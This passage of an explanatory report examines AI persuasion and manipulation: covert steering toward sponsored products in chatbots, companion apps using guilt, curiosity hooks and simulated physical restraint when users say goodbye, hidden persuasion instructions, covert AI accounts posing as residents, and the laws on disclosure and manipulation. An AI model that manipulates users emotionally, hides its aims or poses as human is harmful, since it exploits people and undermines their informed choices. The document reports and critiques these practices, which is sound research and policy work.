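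Participants then learned about the sponsorship and could change their minds. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group. It fell by 1.2 points in the search page group, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. About 35% of people in the persuasion groups had kept the book, so roughly one in seven of them gave it up. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels.

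### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October the company was selling ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. In a test of 50,000 prompts by the firm SE Ranking, reported in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026), ads appeared on 25–30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode.

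OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers, that they are labeled "sponsored" and kept separate from the answer, and that advertisers never see people's chats. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. The conversation therefore affects which ad appears. OpenAI says the ad doesn't affect the answer, but users have no way to check this.

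*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the different choices other companies have made. Microsoft also keeps paid ads separate from the chatbot's response. Anthropic has said that Claude will stay free of ads, including product placements that users didn't ask for. Google can place ads above, below and, in some markets, inside the AI summaries in its search results. Goldman (2026) reported that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

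Companies can change these policies, and OpenAI has already changed some. In February it ruled out ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. By August it was accepting some health and finance ads, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to OpenAI's ad rules since March. Before the ads launched, *ChatGPT could prioritize sponsored content as part of ad strategy*, from Tom's Hardware, cited a report that OpenAI staff had discussed favouring sponsored content within answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue.

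In the book experiment, putting sponsored products first had little effect, while letting the model argue for them more than doubled their share. This suggests that a company that confines ads to a box below the answer gives up most of the influence it could sell.

Early returns for advertisers seem modest. According to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026), a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to match Google's rate of return, but one known advertiser paid $1.72. OpenAI also earns little ad revenue per user, roughly a dollar a year, based on the annualised ad revenue of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and its advertisers therefore have reasons to want a more persuasive format.

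In September, OpenAI announced a test of what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with the advertiser's own AI agent inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this labelled conversation is "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the user's original chat. The advertiser supplies the agent's instructions and product list and can have it collect sales leads, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026).

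The closest match to a Sponsored Agent in the book experiment is the persuasive chatbot with labels, and 55.5% of the people who used it still chose a sponsored book. But that chatbot seemed to be comparing a catalogue of books on the user's behalf, while a Sponsored Agent openly represents one business. People may find it easier to discount what a salesperson says than the advice of an adviser who favours a few sponsored products, though the experiment didn't test this.

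### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three collections of real conversations, users said goodbye in 12–23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to reply.

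The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 goodbyes each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. The share of answers that two coders judged emotionally manipulative varied widely:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: none

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and its result shows that a companion can let users leave. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed that they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or acted out physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

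The audit doesn't show whether anyone at these companies planned this. A developer may have written it into the system prompt, or a model may have learned it in training. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters. Appeals to guilt are among the eight cues for manipulation regardless of who put them there, but a company that never intended them would have been careless rather than pursuing a hidden aim.

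De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a randomly assigned message, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

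| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Says the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
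| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. The curiosity hook worked best, adding about 82 seconds. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

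Curiosity explained some of the effect of the "one more thing" message, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. With all five tactics, anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, because they told the chatbot off and left. Guilt had no detectable effect, but people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, and few would feel guilty about leaving so soon. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the manipulative message. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite about it, and one offered to talk again that evening even though the chatbot had "grabbed" them.

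Averaged over all conversations, the gain in time is tiny. The five tactics added about 44 seconds on average. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4% of goodbyes get a manipulative answer:

12% × 37.4% × 44 seconds ≈ 2 seconds per conversation

In long conversations, where half of users say goodbye, the average is about 8 seconds. The heaviest users therefore get the most pressure. These figures don't measure whether the tactics bring people back sooner or sell more subscriptions, which would matter more to a company than a few seconds.

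User anger can discourage a company from using the cruder tactics. Claiming to exist only for the user gained the least extra time and made people far more likely to say they would quit, so a sensible company would drop it. A message in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm hurt the company even more, and people who read it were also more inclined to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The curiosity hook was the most effective tactic. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to quit, complain or want the company punished, so the threat of losing customers gives a company no reason to stop using it.

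### Customers who come by themselves

Political operators lose most of their potential influence before a conversation begins, and sellers don't. On the optimistic assumptions used earlier, a thousand campaign texts persuade half a voter. A thousand people using a shop's assistant are already in a conversation:

1,000 × 34.4% = 344 purchases changed

This figure comes from an experiment with free books, so it is surely too high for most real shopping. Even a tenth of it would be 34 purchases, nearly 70 times the campaign's result.

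Customers also raise the seller's subject themselves, for example by asking for a good thriller. OpenAI makes much the same point to advertisers when it describes people using ChatGPT while "comparing ideas, or working toward a decision". By contrast, the chatbot with hidden instructions about basic income had few natural openings, because people wanted to talk about other things. The seller's influence also doesn't have to last, since the customer may pay within minutes.

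Influencing users is even easier for the operator of a companion app, because the operator mainly wants the conversation to continue. The conversation can be about anything, and the same person may return every day. Operators of general chatbots that carry ads have a weaker form of this incentive. OpenAI charges for some ads by the number of times people see them, so longer conversations could bring in more money. Its advertising principles rule out optimising for engagement, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*.

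### Whether users want to be persuaded

Companies can reply that people ask for recommendations and like friendly chatbots. Few people want to read 5,495 book descriptions, and participants in all the chatbot groups were more satisfied than those who used the search page. OpenAI argues that ads help people discover products and fund free access, and it reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of user trust. A friend who says "you're leaving already?" is usually just being friendly, and De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that AI companions reduce loneliness.

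This is a good defence of chatbots that recommend things or are warm, but a weaker defence of the tactics in these experiments. People who used the neutral chatbot were also more satisfied than the search users, so a shop can offer the convenience without secretly favouring some products. The chatbots did not make people more confident that the book suited them. In the follow-up on goodbyes, people who got the curiosity hook were more curious than people who got a neutral answer, but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than they did.

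A fairer test of what users want is whether they still accept the influence once they know about it. In the book experiment, about six in seven of those who had kept their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had steered them. Steering someone towards an equally good novel does little harm, but steering her to a flight that costs twice as much does more, and she would probably object if she saw the cheaper one.

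For companions, the answer probably depends on the user. Most adults in a paid study can ignore a chatbot's attempts to keep them talking when they started using it only 15 minutes earlier. The experiments didn't test teenagers or people who have confided in the same companion for months. De Freitas and colleagues say teenagers make up a large share of the apps' users and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence.

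## Laws that make chatbots say what they are

Someone who gets a message from a bot may not know that it is a bot, who runs it or what the operator wants. Legislators have mostly dealt with the first problem. Several American states and the European Union now require some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, but the laws differ on which bots they cover and how much the operator must reveal.

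| Law | What the person must learn | When | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | It is a bot | No set time | None in the section itself | In force since July 2019 |
| New Jersey bot law | It is a bot | At the outset | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 | In force since July 2020 |
| North Dakota political content law | AI generated the content | In the content | None in the section itself | In force since August 2025 |
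| New Jersey election chatbot bill | The content comes from generative AI | Before the content | $6,000, then $12,000 | Proposed; last recorded action in May 2026 |
| New York companion law | It is not a human | At the start, then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | In force |
| California companion law | It is artificial, not human | If a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since January 2026 |
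| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | They are dealing with AI | By the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since August 2026 |

### Bots that seek votes or sales

California's 2019 bot law (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*) forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the *content* of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) describes the law much more broadly, as requiring any bot that communicates with a person in the state to disclose itself.

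So a campaign bot that calls itself Sam and answers accurately about the candidate's record may be legal, because it misleads voters about being a bot but arguably not about the content of its answers. Even if the operator meant to deceive voters, a prosecutor would have to prove it. The law gives individuals no right to sue, although Mondaq's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests they might try suing under the state's unfair competition law.

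*California AB 410* (2025) would have kept this rule and added a separate duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously. The bill passed the Assembly, but a Senate committee shelved it that August.

New Jersey copied the idea without the intent requirement. The state legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) requires the operator of an online bot to disclose it at the outset whenever the bot advertises or sells goods or property, or seeks support for a candidate, party or public question. But the law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or app, which probably leaves out ordinary text messages.

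North Dakota's law covers political content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human". The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires such content to carry the sentence "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE", in capitals. The law exempts content that uses AI only to generate text. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, but neither statute requires this.

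New Jersey's new bill would cover texting. O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) says the bill defines a chatbot as any application, web interface or program that simulates human conversation in text or sound. The bill would apply when a chatbot gives voters information about how to vote, election results, or a candidate's record, positions or qualifications. That would include a neutral service that only gives out polling hours. The bill seems to leave out bots that argue for or against a ballot measure, which the state's existing law covers if they are online. The bill went to the Appropriations Committee on 11 May, according to the New Jersey General Assembly's *A 4729* (2026).

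The size of the proposed penalty depends on what counts as an offence. Suppose a campaign's bot has 10,000 undisclosed conversations. If each is a separate offence, the total is:

$6,000 + 9,999 × $12,000 ≈ $120 million

If the whole programme counts as one offence, the campaign owes $6,000, less than the $10,000 it would spend to send a million texts at one cent each.

### Companion chatbots

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

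New York's law is the simplest. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Every user gets the notices, including those who already know they are talking to software.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company generally has to tell users that its companion chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. However, the company must always tell users it knows to be minors, and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law defines a companion as a system *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, and it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or research. A general chatbot that people also confide in could therefore count as a companion,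 even if its maker never advertised it as one.

These rules suit the fake dating apps that Anthropic found. A Californian who paid for messages from one of them could sue for at least $1,000 per violation, although collecting the money from a studio in China would be harder. The rules do much less about apps that pressure users to stay. Someone using Replika already knows it is an AI, and a reminder after three hours comes long after most users say goodbye. New York has since gone further for children, with a law signed in October that prohibits a dozen kinds of companion behaviour with under-18s from 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

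### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whatever they talk about. It makes the system's "provider" responsible for ensuring that people are told they are talking to an AI. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. For a campaign bot, this would usually be the texting firm. The company that trained the underlying model has this duty only for its own chatbots.

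The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means. They rule out a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, and a vague word such as "assistant". The Wisconsin bot that introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" might have failed that standard. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects repeated reminders when the chatbot is a companion or the user is a child or in distress. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

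A provider can skip the notice if the AI is obvious, which the Commission limits to cases where an average person would have "almost no doubt left". The Commission also exempts AI drafts that a human properly reviews and sends as the main person in the conversation. This exemption doesn't apply just because staff could step in.

The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. This comes closer to identifying the operator than any of the American rules do.

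Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI to produce text published to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text, including its facts, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission adds that the name and contact details of the person or company taking responsibility should be public. An operator of fake news sites, like the French network that used Claude, could therefore avoid the label only by revealing who it was.

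Most of Article 50 took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, but the requirement that AI output carry machine-readable marks has only just begun to apply to systems already on the market. The EU gave those systems until 2 December to comply.

### AI voices and AI texts

American federal law treats speech and text differently. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling a mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under this law. Such a call must also begin with a statement of who is responsible for it.

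The ruling doesn't cover AI text messages, because they have no voice. The same law restricts texts sent with an automatic dialling system, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates random or sequential numbers. Campaigns text people from voter lists, so they don't need such equipment. Even where this restriction applies, it doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI writes the replies.

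A campaign whose model speaks its answers aloud must get consent and identify itself, while one that sends the same answers in writing can usually avoid both rules. This distinction made more sense when a machine could leave a recorded message but couldn't hold a conversation by text.

### A campaign text conversation

Suppose a volunteer presses a button that sends a million voters the message "Hi, it's Sam with the Rivera campaign. What matters most to you this year?" One voter replies that she is worried about her rent. An AI answers as Sam, describes Rivera's housing plan accurately and asks whether she plans to vote.

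- **California:** probably no disclosure, because the information is accurate. It is also unclear whether a text message counts as communicating "online".
- **North Dakota:** none, because the AI only generates text.
- **New Jersey today:** probably none by text. If the same conversation took place in a chat window on Rivera's website, Sam would have to disclose at the outset.
- **New Jersey under the bill:** a notice before Sam describes the housing plan.
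- **The EU:** a notice by Sam's first AI-written reply. The opening text could go without one if a human really wrote and sent it.

The companion laws don't apply, because Sam talks about housing and voting and doesn't offer the voter a relationship. In most of the United States, the campaign can legally let her think Sam is a volunteer, as long as it breaks no other law. If Sam falsely told the voter that Rivera had already secured a rent freeze, California's law would be much easier to apply, because the bot would be deceiving her about the content of the conversation.

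### Ten covert accounts

Suppose a construction company runs ten AI accounts on a town forum that pose as residents, praise a planned bypass and invent stories about sitting in traffic. If the council will make the decision, none of the state bot laws apply, because there is no public vote to influence and nobody is selling anything. If the bypass is on the ballot, New Jersey's existing law fits the case well, because the accounts seek support for a public question online without disclosing that they are bots. California's law could apply too, because the invented stories deceive readers about the content of the posts as well as their author.

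A company could try to escape both laws by having an employee approve each comment. California defines a bot as an account whose posts are substantially all "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). A court would have to decide whether clicking "approve" makes a comment the result of a person. North Dakota's law might apply if the company used AI to make realistic faces for its imaginary residents' profile pictures.

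The EU would require more. Its guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves, and the company would also have to label comments that inform the public about the bypass. The labelling duty doesn't cover purely personal use of AI, so an enthusiast who posted AI-written comments in his spare time could leave them unlabelled.

The EU also excludes AI systems built and used solely for scientific research. For example, the Commission says researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human don't have to disclose the AI. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore fall outside Article 50, though research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

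None of the state laws would require the company to reveal that it runs all ten accounts. If each comment were labelled "AI-generated", readers would know that the author isn't a neighbour, but they might still think ten different people had set up the bots. The EU's advice that agents should name whoever they act for would solve this, if a forum account counts as an agent.

Disclosure laws do even less about a provider that steers its own users. Everyone in the basic income experiment knew they were talking to an AI. A company that gave its chatbot the same hidden instruction could fully meet the duty to disclose the AI by putting a notice above every conversation. The rules against manipulation determine whether it could lawfully hide its aim.

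### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no well-known case of a regulator penalising anyone under these disclosure laws. The EU's rules have applied for only four months, but California's bot law is more than seven years old.

American states have been more active under older laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws against AI products. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in coordinated cases. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that they allege unfair and deceptive trade practices, mainly because OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe. The FCC also used a different rule for its best-known penalty involving an AI voice, fining the political consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million for falsifying the caller ID.

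Despite this record, the disclosure laws may still have some effect, since companies may comply because a notice costs little. But a covert operator has to be found before the laws can be enforced, and the laws don't help with that. California and New Jersey both exempt the platforms, which are in the best position to notice that many accounts belong to one company.

### Whether an AI label weakens the message

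Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told participants, at random, that the message was by an expert AI model, that it was by a human policy expert, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

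| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| AI label compared with human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Of the people told that an AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, so they had noticed the label. The label also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. At the unfavourable end of the first range, a label would reduce the message's 9.74 points by 1.73, or 18%, so a label may have a moderate effect but is unlikely to have a large one.

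A campaign that doesn't say who writes its texts resembles the unlabelled condition, in which 39% of readers assumed a human author, 31% assumed an AI and the rest weren't sure. A covert account claims to be human, so the second row is the better guide, and there the loss could be as high as 30%. Among people who believed what they were told about the author, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. That figure may exaggerate the effect, because leaving out people who doubted the label removed more of the human-label group, and those people may have been the more sceptical readers.

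Older studies found different effects from labelling messages as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several in which people rated labelled arguments as less persuasive or said they disliked AI-written vaccine messages, and another in which the label had a minimal negative effect. The results may differ partly because of what the researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how much it changes their views, so a reader can think less of an argument because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded.

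The experiment tested written messages, not conversations, but Chen and colleagues' chatbots were also equally persuasive whether they claimed to be human or AI. Both studies used policy arguments, which don't depend much on who makes them. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for human-sounding appeals. If they are right, disclosure would most weaken invented personal stories like those the Reddit bots told, because an AI label exposes them as lies. It would have little effect on a chatbot that lists facts.

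### "This is an AI" and "this is trying to change your mind"

Telling people an operator's aim seems to reduce persuasion more than telling them it uses AI. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's 2026 study, warning readers that the model was biased against their party cut persuasion by 28%. That is more than the largest reduction consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' data for an AI label compared with no label, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks. The sponsored book experiment and the *Nature* study found that people can still be persuaded when they know the aim.

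"Biased against your party" is also a much stronger warning than any campaign would give about itself. Compare two introductions that Sam might use:

> I'm an AI assistant.

> I'm an AI run by the Rivera campaign. My job is to persuade you to vote for her.

The first statement satisfies nearly every law in this section. The second is only a few words longer and helps the voter judge everything that follows. None of the American disclosure laws described here requires it, and the EU's guidelines on agents require only the part about who runs the AI. Nobody has tested how much the second statement would reduce the effect of a campaign's texts. The reduction might be small, since most voters assume that a candidate's campaign wants their vote. It would make a bigger difference for an operator whose aim people don't suspect, such as a campaign running a supposed hospital information line.

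### The case for disclosure if persuasion stays the same

Disclosure laws can be justified without showing that disclosure weakens persuasion, because people have an interest in deciding whom they talk to and what they reveal. A voter might tell a volunteer about her debts but not want the same details kept in a searchable log. Concealing a chatbot takes that choice away from people who would have left the conversation had they known, even if it doesn't change their opinions.

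Disclosure also makes operators easier to hold to account. A regulator can check a transcript to see whether a notice appeared, while proving manipulation may require evidence of what the operator intended. If the notice names the operator, reporters and opponents know whom to question about a false promise. The label "AI" alone helps them much less, because thousands of organisations could be running the chatbot.

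### Objections to disclosure

In the United States, the First Amendment limits disclosure laws because they compel speech. The Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising in *Zauderer* (1985), but it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre* (1995). A shop's chatbot is therefore easier to regulate than a campaign's. Requiring a bot to say it is an AI is probably easier to defend than requiring it to name its operator, since an operator can admit to using AI and stay anonymous. But the operator's name and aim are likely to be more useful to voters. California's intent requirement reduces the constitutional risk by limiting the law to deception, but it also makes the law hard to use.

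Disclosure can also penalise honest campaigns more than covert networks. The public dislikes AI outreach, so campaigns lose goodwill when they label their bots, while networks that hide theirs avoid any penalty unless somebody catches them. A $2,500 fine for failing to announce a bot won't deter a fraudster who is already risking prison.

Labelling laws could even help operators who break them. Many people are unsure whether a person or a bot wrote an unlabelled message. If most legitimate bots carried a label, readers might start to assume that unlabelled messages came from humans, which would make a bot posing as a neighbour more believable. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring platforms to look for undisclosed bots, instead of relying on operators to disclose them.

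## Limits on manipulation and duties for platforms and AI companies

A chatbot can say in every message that it is an AI and still manipulate the person reading. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some of this manipulation. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine for a company that breaks it is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for hiding that a chatbot is an AI. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two more prohibited practices.

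### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system. A regulator has to show that the system used a manipulative technique, that the technique distorted someone's behaviour, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to follow. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains each condition. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that authorities have to judge each system case by case.

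The technique can be subliminal (a flashed image, for example), "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. A technique can count as "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody intended it to manipulate. The Commission says the ban can cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate people because its training rewarded that. Accidental false claims usually don't count if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but this exception doesn't cover systems meant for sensitive subjects such as health or elections. The ban is therefore more likely to apply to a campaign's bot that invents a tax promise than to a general chatbot that gets the same tax wrong.

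To distort behaviour, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A system meets this condition if it has either this objective or this effect. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider an individual if the manipulation was tailored to that person. The Commission borrows from consumer law, including a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if the seller presents it in a distorting way. On that reading, a chatbot that selects true but suggestive facts could meet the condition.

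The harm must be significant. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but not voting differently. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines mention wider harm to society only as something that can compound harm to individuals. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that profiling voters for political targeting might have a "significant effect" on them under data protection law without causing significant harm.

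### The ban applied to four chatbots

| Chatbot | Manipulative technique? | Distorted behaviour? | Significant harm? | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign bot that invents a deadline to save a hospital | Yes | Probably, if people pledge because of it | Hard to show | Probably not |
| AI that runs a romance scam | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the losses are large | Yes |
| Companion app that guilt-trips users who say goodbye | Yes | Slightly | Not from one goodbye | Only if it fosters serious dependence |
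| General chatbot with a hidden instruction about basic income | Probably | That is its aim, but the measured effect was tiny | No | Probably not |

The campaign bot's lies pressure voters into making a pledge, but the pledge doesn't injure or impoverish anyone. The case would change if a patient believed the hospital was closing and put off an operation, because that would be physical harm. An honest campaign bot would count as lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as influence that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide.

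The scam fits the ban best. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative and one that offers fraudulent products. Small losses may not qualify, because the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be material, and victims of the Date Bait dating scam may have lost as little as $70 each. Fraud is already a crime everywhere, so Article 5 mainly adds a regulator's power to act against whoever supplies the system before it has any victims. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers suppliers based outside the EU, though fining a syndicate in Cambodia would be hard.

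Under the guidelines, a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour can be prohibited if that could lead to serious harm such as suicide, but an app that is merely more engaging because it seems human is not prohibited. Keeping someone talking for an extra forty seconds after a goodbye is trivial, but the Commission says short-lived effects can add up if they happen often, so an app that does this every evening is at more risk of being prohibited. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation, which protects teenagers. It doesn't protect lonely adults as such, because anyone can be lonely, although the general ban might.

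The hidden instruction about basic income is manipulation under the hidden-aim test, but the ban probably doesn't cover it because changing someone's view of a policy doesn't cause them significant harm. A shop that secretly steers customers faces tighter limits, because EU consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. That law applies to purchases but not votes, so EU law handles covert political influence worse than any other kind of manipulation.

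Enforcement depends partly on complaints, which anyone can file with a national authority. Complaints work better against scams than against hidden steering, because people have to notice something before they can complain.

### Duties on platforms and political advertisers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on social networks and search engines. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the European Commission, their assessments should consider deliberate manipulation and automated exploitation of the service, which would include networks of AI personas. One of these services could therefore break the law by ignoring such a network run by someone else.

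The platform duties apply to services that spread information to the public, so they largely don't cover private messages. A chatbot on a company's own website may not be part of a platform.

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, is more relevant to campaigns. It requires political advertisements to be recognisable as political and to explain how the advertiser targeted people, including any use of AI. Online, political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity, or target anyone more than a year below voting age.

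The consent rule would sharply reduce the *people contacted* term of the influence formula. An American campaign can buy a list of phone numbers, pick out the undecided voters and text them all. A European campaign that did the same through a messaging app would need each person's consent first. The regulation's definition of political advertising includes messages delivered by any means, but its targeting rules cover only online advertising, so it's less clear whether they apply to ordinary text messages. It's also unclear whether each reply in a conversation is an advertisement. A campaign can attach a notice to a message it sends to everybody, but an AI writes a different answer for each voter.

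Platforms and messaging services also set their own rules. WhatsApp's terms forbid bulk and automated messages from ordinary accounts. Because its chats are encrypted, it has to judge accounts by their behaviour, such as how many strangers they write to. American phone carriers make organisations register before they send mass texts from ordinary numbers. Carriers learn from registration who is sending the messages, but not whether an AI writes them.

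| Rule | Does it reach private one-to-one chats? |
|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Yes |
| DSA rule on deceptive interfaces | No, it covers the platform's own design |
| DSA duties on systemic risk | Mostly not |
| EU political advertising regulation | Probably a campaign's opening message; unclear for the replies |
| Messaging services' own rules | Yes, but an encrypted service can't read the messages |
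| AI companies' usage rules | Yes, if the operator uses the company's servers |

### What AI companies let campaigns do

OpenAI sets the strictest limit on campaign chatbots. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, forbid customers to manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities, or use its services for political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* specifies that nobody may use its models to produce campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public chatbot that talks to voters. The ban covers individual supporters as well as official campaigns. It still applies when a person approves each personalised message, although human review exempts some AI-written text from the EU's disclosure rules.

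Campaigns may still use OpenAI's models for internal memos, data analysis, translation, and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. The limits apply to politics and not to all persuasion, since OpenAI is also testing advertisements that open a conversation with a company's sales agent.

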